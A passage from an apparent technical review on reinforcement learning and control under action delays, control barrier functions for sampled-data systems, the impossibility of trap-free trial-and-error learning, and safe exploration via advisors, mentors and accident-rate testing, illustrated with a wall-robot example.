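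In a deterministic environment, an agent can work out where the machine is now from where it was five steps ago and the commands it has received since, so an old observation is as good as a fresh one. Randomness adds uncertainty at every step that no calculation can remove. In their proof, Riemer and colleagues use a machine with many states arranged in a ring, each with one correct action. At every step the machine stays where it is with probability $p$ and otherwise moves to the next state. An action chosen for a five-step-old state is correct only if the machine has not moved since.

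The formula slightly overstates the loss on this machine when delays are long. After ten steps at $p = 0.9$, the machine is more likely to have moved on by one state (39 per cent) than to have stayed (35 per cent). An agent that allows for this loses 0.61 units per step instead of 0.65.

Randomness matters only when it changes the best action, as Riemer and colleagues note in a tighter version of the bound. If the wall robot's wheel slips by a centimetre when the robot is a metre and a half from the wall, the right action is still to drive. The same slip near the last point where the robot can brake in time may decide whether it hits the wall.

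### Games and simulated bodies under delay

Riemer and colleagues tested staggering with deep Q-learning agents playing games that ran at their normal speed of about 60 frames a second and never paused for them. The default behaviour was to press no button.

In *Pokémon Blue*, the agents had to get through 295 battles and, in a separate test, catch 93 wild Pokémon. With a network of 100 million parameters, the agent that computed one action at a time acted once every 70 frames, or about every 1.2 seconds, and progressed more slowly than the staggered agent. The difference was smaller for networks of 1 million and 10 million parameters, which acted every 5 and 8 frames. This is consistent with the game taking up to 17 frames to react to a button. The two agents made about the same progress per button press, so the staggered agent's advantage came from pressing more often. The staggered agent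 also learned in separate processes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of staggered inference.

*Tetris* leaves less time, because a piece that lands in the wrong place stays there. Agents that computed one action at a time did no better than random play at the delays of networks with a million parameters or more. Staggered agents scored much higher, even at the delay of a billion-parameter network, which was 596 frames, or ten seconds. For the main results, Riemer and colleagues simulated these delays by measuring how long networks of each size took and training a small network with the corresponding delay. The results therefore show the effect of delay rather than how well a very large network learns, although a trial with networks of the actual sizes followed the same general trend. Play in both Game Boy games was also far below human level. A policy that copes with ten-second-old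 images of *Tetris* is probably not reacting to individual pieces, and Riemer and colleagues expect that more skilful play would suffer more from delay.

Results from two Atari games confirm that randomness makes delays harder to handle. The opponent in *Boxing* moves very unpredictably, and the agents could hardly maintain human-level play with a delay. *Krull* is predictable enough that they beat the human score despite a long delay.

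On hardware, the default behaviour matters as much as the number of steps it fills. An agent that does nothing in *Pokémon* can still win later, but in *Tetris* it permanently loses opportunities. Riemer and colleagues suggest designing a default that is safe to rely on. For the wall robot, that would mean braking when no new command arrives. Repeating the last command would be dangerous, because that command is usually to drive.

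Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured the effect of delay on the same four simulated bodies they used to study repeated actions. A buffer between the agent and the simulator held back actions or observations for up to 20 steps, or rewards for up to 100. Final returns fell as the delay grew, even though the agents trained with it from the start. Delayed actions and delayed observations did similar damage, because in both cases an action takes effect some steps after the state it was chosen for. Delayed rewards did much less damage. Most returns fell clearly only when the delay approached 100 steps, probably because the agent could still credit a late reward to the action that had earned it. The humanoid, whose many joints make it harder to tell which action earned which reward, lost performance sooner.

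### Adding recent actions to the state

Some of this loss comes from missing information rather than randomness. Suppose the wall robot has a latency of two steps and receives the measurement "30 centimetres from the wall, full speed". Two more commands have gone out since that measurement. If both were to brake, the robot has already slowed down, but if both were to drive, it is about to crash. A policy that receives only the measurement must respond the same way in both cases.

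This breaks the Markov assumption. Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show how for a delay of one step. The agent observes $s_{t-1}$ and picks $a_t$, and the probability of the next state is a product of three factors, summed over the state and action that the agent does not observe:

$$P(s_{t+1}\mid s_{t-1},a_t)=\sum_{s_t,\,a_{t-1}} P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;P(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\;\pi(a_{t-1}\mid s_{t-2})$$

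The first two factors describe the machine and stay the same, but the third is the agent's policy, which changes throughout training and usually involves random exploration. A deterministic machine therefore appears random and changeable to the agent, which slows and destabilises learning. If the state includes the previous action $a_{t-1}$, the third factor drops out. With a longer delay, the state has to include every action since the last available observation.

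Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe an early use of this idea on a robot vehicle whose brakes responded late. Todd Hester and Peter Stone added recent history to the vehicle's state so that the algorithm could learn the effect of the delay.

The remedy requires the recent actions to be available when the network starts computing. In the staggered scheme, when one copy of the network begins its 100-millisecond calculation, the other four are still computing the actions that will take effect before its own. Riemer and colleagues therefore could not add these actions to the state.

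### Shorter paths through the network and explicit clock times

Anokin and colleagues found a way to bring in recent information late in the computation. In a pipeline, the first layer of a network starts on the next observation as soon as it has passed its result for the current one to the second layer. A network with five layers that take 20 milliseconds each can therefore deliver an action every 20 milliseconds without needing five copies of the network. On standard hardware, this kind of parallel computation sped up inference by 6 to 350 per cent. An observation still needs 100 milliseconds to pass through all five layers.

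Anokin and colleagues added temporal skip connections to shorten that delay. These carry newer observations and the latest actions directly to the later layers, so each action is based on extensive processing of an old observation and brief processing of a recent one. In a maze, for example, the layout changes little, so the old observation is good enough for planning a route, while the new one gives the agent's present position. The delay factor in the regret bound falls from $1-p^5$ to $1-p$, or from 0.41 to 0.10 for $p = 0.9$.

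The bound describes the loss that no policy can avoid, and a real network may lose more. The newest observation passes through only one layer, which may be too simple to use it well. In simulated walking tasks and small games, agents with skip connections and recent history in their state often performed about as well as an agent whose network computed instantly, as long as each layer took little time. The agents' value network trained without any delay.

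All these methods work best when the delay is known and constant, but on a real robot it can vary from one moment to the next. In *Chronos Policy*, Wang, Clark and Song (2026) address this by giving the policy the times when each sensor reading was taken and when each action will take effect. They varied both times during training, and on the physical robot they estimated the current delay from recent ones. Their policy learns by imitating demonstrations, so the results do not directly measure how much reinforcement learning would gain from this approach.

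The benefit was greatest when a simulated robot had to pick moving objects off a conveyor belt, where an image 200 milliseconds old shows the object in a place it has already left. The table compares the success rates with those of a standard imitation policy that assumes fixed timing.

| Timing in the conveyor task | Fixed-timing policy | Policy with clock times |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 73.1% | 82.0% |
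| Moderate changes in sensor timing | 15.6% | 77.6% |
| Inference delays of up to 200 ms | 1.8% | 76.4% |
| Changes in both | 0% | 32.7% |

Varying the timing in training helped much less when the policy was not given clock times. Average success in the conveyor task under altered timing rose from 6.3 per cent for the fixed-timing policy to 26.9 per cent. Clock times made less difference in an object-pivoting task, where nothing moves on its own. With delays of up to 200 milliseconds, success was 60.2 per cent with clock times and 51.3 per cent without.

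### The barrier condition and the wall

These remedies raise the average reward or success rate, but a robot that does well on average can still hit the wall between two measurements. To rule that out, engineers need a condition that each command must meet to keep the robot in its safe set until the next command.

Control barrier functions provide such a condition for a controller that acts continuously. The designer chooses a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. As Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, set out, the machine stays in the safe set if the controller always satisfies

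$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. On the boundary it may not fall at all. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = a\,h$ with a constant $a$ per second. The condition is stricter than necessary, because it also limits how fast the machine may approach the boundary, but this makes it more robust to disturbances. Safety filters often use it to decide which commands to replace.

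For the wall robot, let $h$ be its distance $x$ from the wall, and suppose for simplicity that it reaches any commanded speed $v$ at once. Driving towards the wall changes the distance at the rate $-v$, so the barrier condition becomes

$$v \le a\,x$$

The robot's speed may be at most $a$ times its distance from the wall. If the robot continuously adjusted its speed to this limit, the distance would shrink as $x_0 e^{-at}$, and the robot would never touch the wall.

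A digital controller measures the distance only every $T$ seconds and holds the command in between, which engineers call a zero-order hold. If the robot drives at the highest speed the condition permits at each measurement, the next distance is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - T\,a\,x_k = (1-aT)\,x_k$$

When $aT \le 1$, the new distance is never negative. The distance falls steadily while the robot holds its command, so it can't be negative between actions either, and the robot never hits the wall.

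Now let $a = 5$ per second and $T = 0.3$ seconds, so that $aT = 1.5$. At 20 centimetres from the wall, the condition permits one metre per second. At that speed, the robot reaches the wall after 0.2 seconds, which is 0.1 seconds before its next measurement. It met the condition when it took the measurement but broke it immediately afterwards, because the distance shrank while the speed stayed the same. Starting further away would not help, because at the highest permitted speed the robot always reaches the wall after $1/a$ seconds. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, state the general result that meeting the barrier condition only at sampling instants does not guarantee safety.

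The distance to the wall works as $h$ only because this robot changes speed instantly. A robot that needs time to brake can be in the safe set and still be certain to crash. For such a robot, $h$ also has to depend on speed, for example by subtracting the braking distance from the distance to the wall.

### One step of delay

Suppose that the robot's commands also arrive one step late. During each step, the robot then drives at a speed computed from the previous distance:

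$$x_{k+1} = x_k - aT\,x_{k-1}$$

Let it start from rest, so that $x_{-1} = x_0$. To see when it stays clear of the wall, let $q_k = x_k/x_{k-1}$ be the share of the distance that is left after a step. Dividing the equation by $x_k$ gives

$$q_{k+1} = 1 - \frac{aT}{q_k}, \qquad q_0 = 1$$

If $aT \le \tfrac14$ and $q_k \ge \tfrac12$, then $q_{k+1}$ is at least $1 - \tfrac14 / \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. Since $q_0 = 1$, every $q_k$ is at least $\tfrac12$, so the robot never uses up more than half of the remaining distance in one step and never reaches the wall. If $aT > \tfrac14$, the share $q$ falls by at least $aT - \tfrac14$ at every step, so it eventually drops to zero or below, meaning the robot has hit the wall.

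With $a = 5$ and $T = 0.1$, $aT$ is 0.5, which is safe without a delay. Starting 20 centimetres from the wall, the robot without a delay is 10, 5 and 2.5 centimetres away after the next three steps. With the delay, it is 10 centimetres away after one step and hits the wall at one metre per second at the end of the second.

One step of delay therefore cuts the highest safe value of $a$ by a factor of four. At $T = 0.1$, it falls from 10 to 2.5 per second, and the permitted speed at 20 centimetres falls from 2 metres per second to 0.5. The robot can recover the loss by accounting for the command already on its way. At each measurement, it subtracts the distance it will cover during the current step and computes its next speed from the remaining distance. If the prediction is exact, the distance shrinks by the factor $1-aT$ in each step, and the limit returns to $aT \le 1$. As in learning with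 delay, knowing the recent actions makes up for an old observation, but only to the extent that the machine is predictable.

In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) also build a known delay into the barrier condition. The usual alternative, a controller that tolerates any delay up to some maximum, is more cautious than it needs to be. They point out that a system's delay is usually fairly easy to measure. They demonstrated their method on a simulated Segway, which falls over unless its controller keeps balancing it.

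### Margins for the time between samples

For most machines, the equations are too complicated to solve exactly as for the wall robot. Designers make the condition at each sample stricter instead, so that it still holds in its original form until the next one:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h) + \nu$$

Breeden and colleagues call the extra amount $\nu$ the controller margin. Near the boundary, this margin rules out movement that the original condition would allow, so the machine has to keep some distance from the boundary. They call the largest such distance, in units of $h$, the physical margin, which indicates how much of the safe set the machine loses.

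The simplest way to choose the margin is to assume the worst about the time between samples. The state cannot move further than $T$ times its top speed, and the terms of the condition cannot change by more than some constant for each unit that the state moves. Multiplying these together gives a sufficient margin. For the wall robot the constant is $a$, and with a top speed of one metre per second and $T = 0.1$ the condition becomes

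$$v \le a\,(x - 0.1\ \text{m})$$

This is safe for every value of $a$. But the permitted speed falls to zero at ten centimetres, the outer edge of the zone where the robot has to stop, so the robot would creep towards the zone without ever earning its reward.

Breeden and colleagues derived a tighter margin by bounding the second derivative of $h$ between samples. Their margin is half the time step times the largest second derivative, with $\alpha(h) = \gamma h/T$ and $\gamma$ at most 1. The wall robot holds a constant speed during each step, so the second derivative is zero and so is the margin. The condition becomes $v \le \gamma x/T$, which is the earlier result that $aT$ may be at most 1.

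The smallest physical margin each method could achieve was calculated for a simulated vehicle steering around a round obstacle with a radius of 10 units. The oldest method contains an exponential factor like the one in Tallec and colleagues' bound on the error from holding actions constant.

| Time step | Older exponential bound | Top-speed bound | Second-derivative bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.2 \times 10^{42}$ | 0.54 | 0.013 |
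| 0.01 | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

A margin larger than the space around the obstacle is useless, even though the proof behind it is correct. Dividing the time step by ten divides the margin based on top speed by ten and the margin based on the second derivative by a hundred.

The margins affected whether the vehicle could complete its task. At a time step of 0.1, the vehicle turned away from its target under the exponential bound and under both versions of the top-speed bound. When Breeden and colleagues tested it in a corridor 0.3 units wide, it got through only with the second-derivative bound and stopped with the others. In a second simulation, a spacecraft had to turn an instrument without pointing it at the sun. With three of the seven variants they tested, it eventually drifted away from its target direction.

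To compute any of these margins, a designer needs a model of the machine, its top speed, and a bound on how sharply its dynamics and $h$ can change. Breeden and colleagues had to cap the spacecraft's rotation rate, because without a cap the margins that apply to the whole safe set were infinite. They could reduce the margins by recomputing them at each sample for only the states the machine could reach within the next step. This was possible for the vehicle, but for the spacecraft the exact set of reachable states was hard to compute in time. They instead used a larger set that contained it, which generally makes the margin bigger.

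The designer also needs a bound on disturbances. Suppose a sloping floor can make the wall robot approach the wall up to $w$ metres per second faster than commanded. The condition $v \le ax - w$ then keeps it safe for $aT \le 1$, because the slope can at most cancel the margin $w$. At $a = 5$ and $w = 0.1$, the robot has to reverse whenever it comes closer than two centimetres to the wall. If the slope is steeper than the designer assumed, the proof no longer applies. Singletary and colleagues treat errors in the measured state similarly, by requiring the barrier condition to hold for every state the machine might be in and every state it could reach from there within one step.

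Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, avoid derivatives of $h$ by predicting its value at the next sample and requiring

$$h(x_{k+1}) - h(x_k) \ge -\gamma(h(x_k)) + \delta$$

Here $\gamma$ is an increasing function that never exceeds $h$ in size, and $\delta$ is a buffer. Without the buffer, the condition keeps the machine safe only at the sampling instants. A robot moving at one metre per second with $T = 0.1$ could be three centimetres in front of a five-centimetre post at one sample and two centimetres behind it at the next. Both positions are safe, but the robot has driven through the post. Tan and colleagues proved that the machine is safe throughout if $\delta$ is at least the product of the steepest slope of $h$, the top speed of the state and $T$. For this robot that is again ten centimetres. The advantage of their method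 is that it also works when a command affects $h$ only after some time, as with a robot that controls its acceleration rather than its speed.

### Practical safety

Instead of calculating a margin, many engineers run the controller as fast as they can and assume that any violation will be small. Singletary and colleagues note that many robots run their control loops faster than 1,000 times a second for this reason. Bahati and colleagues formalized this assumption, known as practical safety. They proved that for any tolerance $d$ greater than zero, there is a time step short enough to keep the machine in the slightly larger set where $h \ge -d$.

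For the wall robot with a top speed of one metre per second, the formula gives a time step of at most the tolerance $d$ divided by the top speed. A tolerance of one centimetre therefore needs at least 100 samples a second. This is cautious, since the exact calculation shows that the robot never touches the wall at 10 samples a second if $a$ is at most 10.

Whether a small violation is acceptable depends on what lies beyond the boundary. If the robot with one step of delay has $aT = 0.3$, just above the limit of 0.25, and starts 20 centimetres from the boundary, it reaches the boundary in the sixth step at about four centimetres per second and would go about two millimetres too far. Nobody would notice this at a line painted on the floor, but it may matter at the edge of a staircase or against a person's hand. Bahati and colleagues argue that even a tiny violation can be catastrophic in safety-critical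 systems.

The theorem assumes that the machine's dynamics and the controller do not change abruptly with the state, that there is a limit to how fast the state can change, that the effect of the commands on $h$ is bounded, and that a slightly negative $h$ means the state is close to the safe set. The more sharply the controller reacts to changes in the state, the shorter the time step must be. This is awkward for a neural network policy, whose output can change a lot when its input changes slightly.

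To avoid violations altogether, Bahati and colleagues then added a term to the controller that always pushes the machine away from the boundary. They proved that the machine stays in the original safe set if the time step is short enough. For the wall robot with $a = 5$ and $T = 0.1$, their bound requires a push of more than 0.5 metres per second. The robot's speed then falls to zero slightly more than ten centimetres from the wall, so it loses about as much space as it does under the top-speed margin. The push also works only where a command can affect $h$, and no controller can help if the machine reaches a part of the boundary where commands have no effect on it.

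A simulation tested the method on a car with a target speed of 22 metres per second, following another car travelling at 13.89. When the simulation started on the boundary of the safe set, the original controller violated the safe distance at every sampling frequency, while the modified one kept to it even at low frequencies. In other runs, the modified controller also violated the distance when it sampled too slowly. The required gap was 1.8 times the square of the speed, or about 350 metres at the speed of the car in front, so the simulation tests the mathematics more than realistic driving.

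Bahati and colleagues admit that the constants that determine a short enough time step are hard to find. The formula is also very cautious, because it assumes that the state always moves away from its last measured value as fast as it can. They therefore also proposed an event-triggered version, which uses the barrier condition to decide when to send a new command. This version needs no formula for the time step, and the proof still guarantees a minimum time between two commands. But the system has to monitor the condition continuously, while digital sensors take measurements at fixed intervals. Bahati and colleagues leave the resulting errors to future work.

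## Why trial and error cannot be made safe without prior knowledge

A barrier condition can keep a robot away from a wall because the designer already knows where the wall is, how fast the robot can move and what its commands do. An agent that learns purely by trial and error starts without this knowledge, and no algorithm can guarantee it both safety and reward. This can be proved using only two environments and one action.

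### Two environments that look the same

Suppose the wall robot stands at the top of a staircase and has two commands, A and B. In the first environment, A takes it to a workplace, where it earns a reward of 1 at every later step, and B sends it down the stairs, where it lies broken and earns 0 forever. In the second, a technician has connected the motor the other way round, so the commands have the opposite effects. The robot's sensors show the same thing in both environments until it moves.

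Marcus Hutter published an example of this form in 2005, and Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses it to show that reinforcement learning in general environments has no solution. The measure is again regret, now relative to the best policy for each environment. Over $m$ steps, the best policy earns $m$ in either environment. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent chooses A. Because it observes the same thing in both environments, $q$ is also the same in both, and the expected regret is

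$$(1-q)\,m \ \text{ in the first}, \qquad q\,m \ \text{ in the second}$$

The expected losses in the two environments add up to $m$, so at least one of them is $m/2$ or more. A policy that always chooses A loses nothing in the first environment and everything in the second. Choosing by coin toss breaks the robot half the time in both. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because the robot gets its first evidence about the wiring only when it falls.

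Researchers call a set of environments learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret in all of them, meaning that its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In this example, the average loss per step stays at one half or more in one of the two environments. The foot of the stairs is a trap, a state from which no later action can recover the lost reward.

Adding a third command that leaves the robot standing still would not change the result, because the robot still could not guarantee both safety and reward. If it never moves, it never falls, but it also earns nothing, so its regret is $m$ in both environments.

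### How standard guarantees avoid traps

Proofs that a learning algorithm works therefore need some assumption that removes traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two common ones. Some proofs assume that the environment has no traps, and others assume that the agent is reset after each episode, as in a simulator.

Leike uses a weaker condition called recoverability. If an agent behaves badly for any length of time and then switches to the best policy, it must be able to recover nearly all of the value, with a shortfall that shrinks to zero over time. Under this condition and some mild requirements on the discounting, an algorithm whose expected value approaches the optimum also has sublinear regret. Recoverability is demanding under the usual fixed discount factor, because the agent's horizon never gets longer and recovery has to become faster and faster.

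Other proofs get around the problem by measuring regret against the best policy from the agent's current state. By this measure, a robot that has fallen down the stairs and broken accumulates no further regret, because no policy could earn any reward from there.

In practice, the algorithms rely on these assumptions. Kosoy points out that algorithms with random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter. Under epsilon-greedy exploration with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and two commands, a robot that already prefers the safe command still has a 5 per cent chance of picking the fatal one on each visit to the staircase. The probability that it falls within 100 visits is 99.4 per cent.

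Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a much more general version for agents that are certain to approach the best possible performance in every environment of a broad class. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because any behaviour it has neglected could lead to a better reward, even one that appears late. The theorem excludes environments that guarantee near-maximal reward forever, where the agent could safely stop exploring. In all others, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent with probability 1. The agent therefore either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Losing that ability can be harmless, as when a locked gate at the top of the stairs keeps the agent from falling down them.

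An agent can also explore too little. Leike describes a result by Laurent Orseau about Bayesian agents, which start with a prior (a probability for each possible environment) and choose whatever has the highest expected reward under it. In some environments, such an agent eventually judges its current behaviour good enough, stops exploring and never reaches the optimum. On a staircase, exploring less is safer only if the behaviour the agent settles on is safe.

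### What the argument leaves open

The staircase argument shows that no algorithm can have sublinear regret in every environment of a set that contains such a pair. It does not show that any particular robot will fall. If an engineer checks the wiring, that rules out one of the two environments and the problem disappears. Partial knowledge helps less, because if 99 per cent of these robots have the normal wiring, choosing A is sensible but one robot in a hundred still falls.

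Prior knowledge can also be wrong, and experience may never correct it. Leike constructs a prior under which an agent believes that any departure from one particular policy will probably lead to zero reward forever. As long as that policy's expected value stays above a small threshold, the agent never departs from it. Nothing it observes can contradict the belief, because the belief concerns only actions it does not take. A very cautious prior can therefore make an agent safe but permanently useless, and a prior that favours a dangerous policy can be just as persistent until the damage occurs.

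Kosoy does not regard the need for prior knowledge as a severe restriction, because people already have that knowledge for any task they can perform themselves. Getting it into the algorithm is harder. Engineers can write it down mathematically, or the agent can consult a person while it learns. Consultation is attractive because much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalise.

### Delegating to an advisor

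In Kosoy's setting, the agent can also delegate a step to an advisor, who acts in its place while the agent observes the choice. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis combines a possible MDP with a possible way for the advisor to behave. The advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it has at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action. An advisor can meet both conditions and still be bad at the task, for example by picking at random among the safe actions.

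The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

At the staircase, the agent has two hypotheses about its wiring. The advisor would use only command A under one and only command B under the other, so neither command passes the check. The agent therefore lets the advisor choose, sees the advisor pick A, and rules out the reversed wiring without risking a fall.

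Kosoy proved that the share of reward the agent loses shrinks at least as fast as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows no faster than $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on delegations rises tenfold and the bound on the lost share falls tenfold. The agent therefore ends up close to the best policy, even if its advisor is far from it.

Doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples both bounds. The proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions. The agent is not quite certain to avoid traps, because it discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold and has a small chance of discarding the true one.

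### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

A robot that measures distance and speed precisely almost never meets the same state twice, so it cannot ask for help once in each state and remember the answers. It has to decide when a new state is similar enough to an old one to reuse its answer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that this approach can work even when mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent.

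The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to propose an action. The agent takes that action if a mentor chose the same one in an earlier state within a set distance of the present state. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor says. It also asks at a few randomly chosen steps to keep the learning method supplied with examples. Both the number of questions and the regret, which is the agent's shortfall against the mentor, grow more slowly than time, so the agent gradually stops needing help. The mentor need not be perfect, so the guarantee still allows the agent to cause accidents, such as driving a robot down the stairs, as often as the mentor would.

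The result needs two conditions. First, the mentor's behaviour must come from a known class of fairly simple rules, such as "brake below some distance". *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) showed that without such a limit, an agent either needs excessive supervision or is almost bound to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who can always avoid one. Second, for many classes of rules, the states must arrive with some randomness, so that they do not keep falling where the agent is least certain.

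The other condition is local generalisation, which means that if the mentor chose an action in one state, taking that action in a similar state has nearly the same effect as the mentor's own choice there. The effects can differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states. Without this condition, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for simple rules.

Local generalisation is hard to satisfy for the wall robot. Suppose the mentor drives at 31 centimetres from the wall and brakes at 30. Driving and braking have clearly different effects at 30 centimetres, even though that state is very close to the one at 31. Plaut and colleagues respond that a good description of the states should treat such cases as dissimilar. In their X-ray example, if the risk of cancer jumps when a spot reaches a diameter of three millimetres, the description should separate spots just below that size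 from spots just above it. The agent needs only the resulting distances, not the description itself. But a distance measure that puts 30 centimetres far from 31 already contains much of the knowledge of when to brake.

The price of the guarantee also rises steeply with the number of quantities that describe the state. For $n$ quantities and $T$ steps, the bounds on regret and on questions grow in proportion to

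$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from constants and a logarithm. The table gives the share of steps on which the agent would ask for help during its first million steps if all the constants were 1.

| Quantities in the state | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 (the wall robot) | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 78 (the four-legged robot in the delay experiments) | 92% |

On the same assumption, the wall robot would need $10^{12}$ steps before the share fell to 1 per cent, which takes about 3,200 years at ten steps a second. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent could need far less help. Plaut and colleagues nevertheless say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting from recorded data, so that the mentor does not have to cover the whole state space. They also note that the algorithm relies on perfect judgements of similarity, and that reliably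 detecting unfamiliar inputs is an open problem.

### Learning without a mentor

Mentors are too expensive to provide one for every robot in a fleet of thousands. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) examines what an agent can achieve if its only safe option is to do nothing. In the paper's model, the agent receives an input at each step and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits, which runs an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works at one familiar input, and its reward changes at a rate of at most $L$ as inputs move away from it.

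Starting with trial and error is provably unsafe in some problems. If very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, then for some reward function, any algorithm that always commits to an option at the first step has an infinite expected loss. Standard algorithms for such problems begin by trying every option at least once, so this result applies to them.

Even an agent that can decline to act may have regret that grows in proportion to the number of steps, $T$. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$ from the familiar point, where the existing policy may either earn 1 per step or lose $LT - 1$. An agent that never commits to the policy gives up $T$ units of reward in the first case, while an agent that commits even once loses about $LT$ in the second.

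Between these limits, the agent can learn. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball around the familiar point with a radius of $\ln T$, which is about 14 for a million steps. It always abstains outside the ball, and inside it divides the space into small cells and commits in each one until the results show harm. Its mistakes inside the ball can be bad, but the limited rate of change keeps them from being ruinous. Regret is sublinear if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, although the agent gives up reward on every input outside the ball.

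The model fits a machine that makes separate decisions, such as a sorting arm that may leave a doubtful object on the belt, better than it fits a moving robot. In the model, the agent's choice does not affect its next input, so there are no traps, and Liaw and Plaut concede that each error is irreparable only for a given number of steps. Doing nothing must also be safe at every moment. The wall robot can abstain while it stands still, but it has no safe option left at full speed five centimetres from the wall, and a drone in flight cannot safely switch off its motors.

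### Counting hours without an accident

An engineer who has no proof can try to establish safety by testing the finished policy. If a machine has an accident in each trial with probability $p$, the probability of $n$ independent trials without one is $(1-p)^n$, or approximately $e^{-pn}$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

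$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A machine that has run for 1,000 hours without an accident could still have an accident rate as high as one in about 330 hours. To show that the rate is below one in 10 million hours, the machine has to run for 30 million hours without an accident, or about 3,400 years of continuous operation. A single accident during the test raises the requirement to about 47 million hours, even if the machine is as safe as claimed.

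The calculation assumes that $p$ stays the same. A policy update can change the accident rate, so the old policy's record does not bound the new policy's rate. An agent that updates its policy after every hour of driving never has more than one hour of evidence about its current policy. Repairing a fault after an accident also restarts the count, because the repair may introduce new faults.

Part of the old policy's safety record could still apply to the new policy if something limited how much the update changed the policy. If no action becomes more than 1.2 times as probable as before, an accident that results from a sequence of $k$ actions becomes at most $1.2^k$ times as probable. This factor is about 6 for ten actions and about 9,000 for fifty actions, the number a robot running at 50 Hz takes in one second. PPO's clipped objective does not enforce this limit on each action.

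Pooling machines shortens the calendar time. A thousand robots with the same policy would collect 30 million hours in about three and a half years, and ten thousand would need about four months. The hours count in full only if the robots fail independently and work in the conditions the claim covers. If they all drive on dry warehouse floors, they provide no evidence about wet ones. If one faulty batch of sensors can disable them all, they amount to far fewer than a thousand separate trials. Pooling doesn't make the test less dangerous. If the true rate is ten times the permitted one, 30 million hours will produce about 30 accidents on average, however many machines share them.

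Simulation can supply the hours without real accidents, but it measures only the accident rate in the simulator, where a cause that nobody modelled never produces an accident, however long the run. Simulation is more useful for hazards that engineers can name. Suppose a person steps in front of the robot once in 10,000 hours. For this hazard alone to stay within the limit, the robot may hit the person in at most one of every 1,000 such encounters. Showing this takes 3,000 encounters without a collision, which would need 30 million hours of ordinary operation but perhaps a few weeks on a test track with dummies, or less in a simulator. This method depends on knowing how often the hazard occurs and on staging realistic encounters, and it leaves out every hazard that engineers have not identified.

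### How people learn dangerous tasks

People rely on prior knowledge when they learn to drive, climb or operate cranes by practice, so the fact that most of them survive does not refute the argument. Before the first lesson, a learner driver knows what a wall is, that collisions injure people and that the brake pedal slows the car. An instructor sits in the next seat and takes over when necessary, much as Kosoy's advisor does. Lessons start at walking pace in an empty car park, where a mistake only scratches a bumper, and move to faster roads later.

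Practising at low speed keeps early mistakes recoverable, but the learner needs further knowledge to apply what it learns at high speed. Suppose the wall robot needs one centimetre to stop from 0.25 metres per second. With the same braking force, it needs sixteen centimetres to stop from one metre per second, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. An agent that knows this law can learn about fast driving from slow driving. If it instead assumes that braking distance grows in proportion to speed, it will start braking four centimetres from the wall and hit it.

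A short test without accidents is no stronger statistical evidence of safety for a person than for a machine. A learner who passes a 40-minute driving test without an accident has shown only that their accident rate is below about 4.5 an hour. Examiners accept such a short test because millions of people have learned in similar ways, and their records indicate how someone who passes is likely to drive. A newly trained neural network has no comparable population to draw on. However, its copies are identical, so evidence about one applies to all of them under the same conditions.

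People also learn from harm that stops short of disaster. Plaut and colleagues mention someone who becomes more careful with food after serious food poisoning, and they acknowledge that their model does not capture this. Near misses could be valuable evidence for robots because they are much more common than accidents, but the learner has to recognise them. The wall robot cannot do so from its reward alone, which is the same whether it stops eight centimetres or two millimetres from the wall.

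## How prior knowledge can keep learning within safe limits

No algorithm can learn safely in every possible environment, but an engineer usually knows something about the machine and the place where it works. That knowledge can go into a safety filter, which checks each command the learning policy proposes and replaces it if necessary. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides such a filter into a monitor that measures how close the machine is to danger, a fallback that supplies a safe action, and a rule that decides when the fallback takes over.

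The methods differ mainly in the prior knowledge they require. This may be the physics of the machine, a controller that already works, a cautious policy and a realistic estimate of what is still unknown, or only a person's sense of when things are about to go wrong.

### A model of the dynamics

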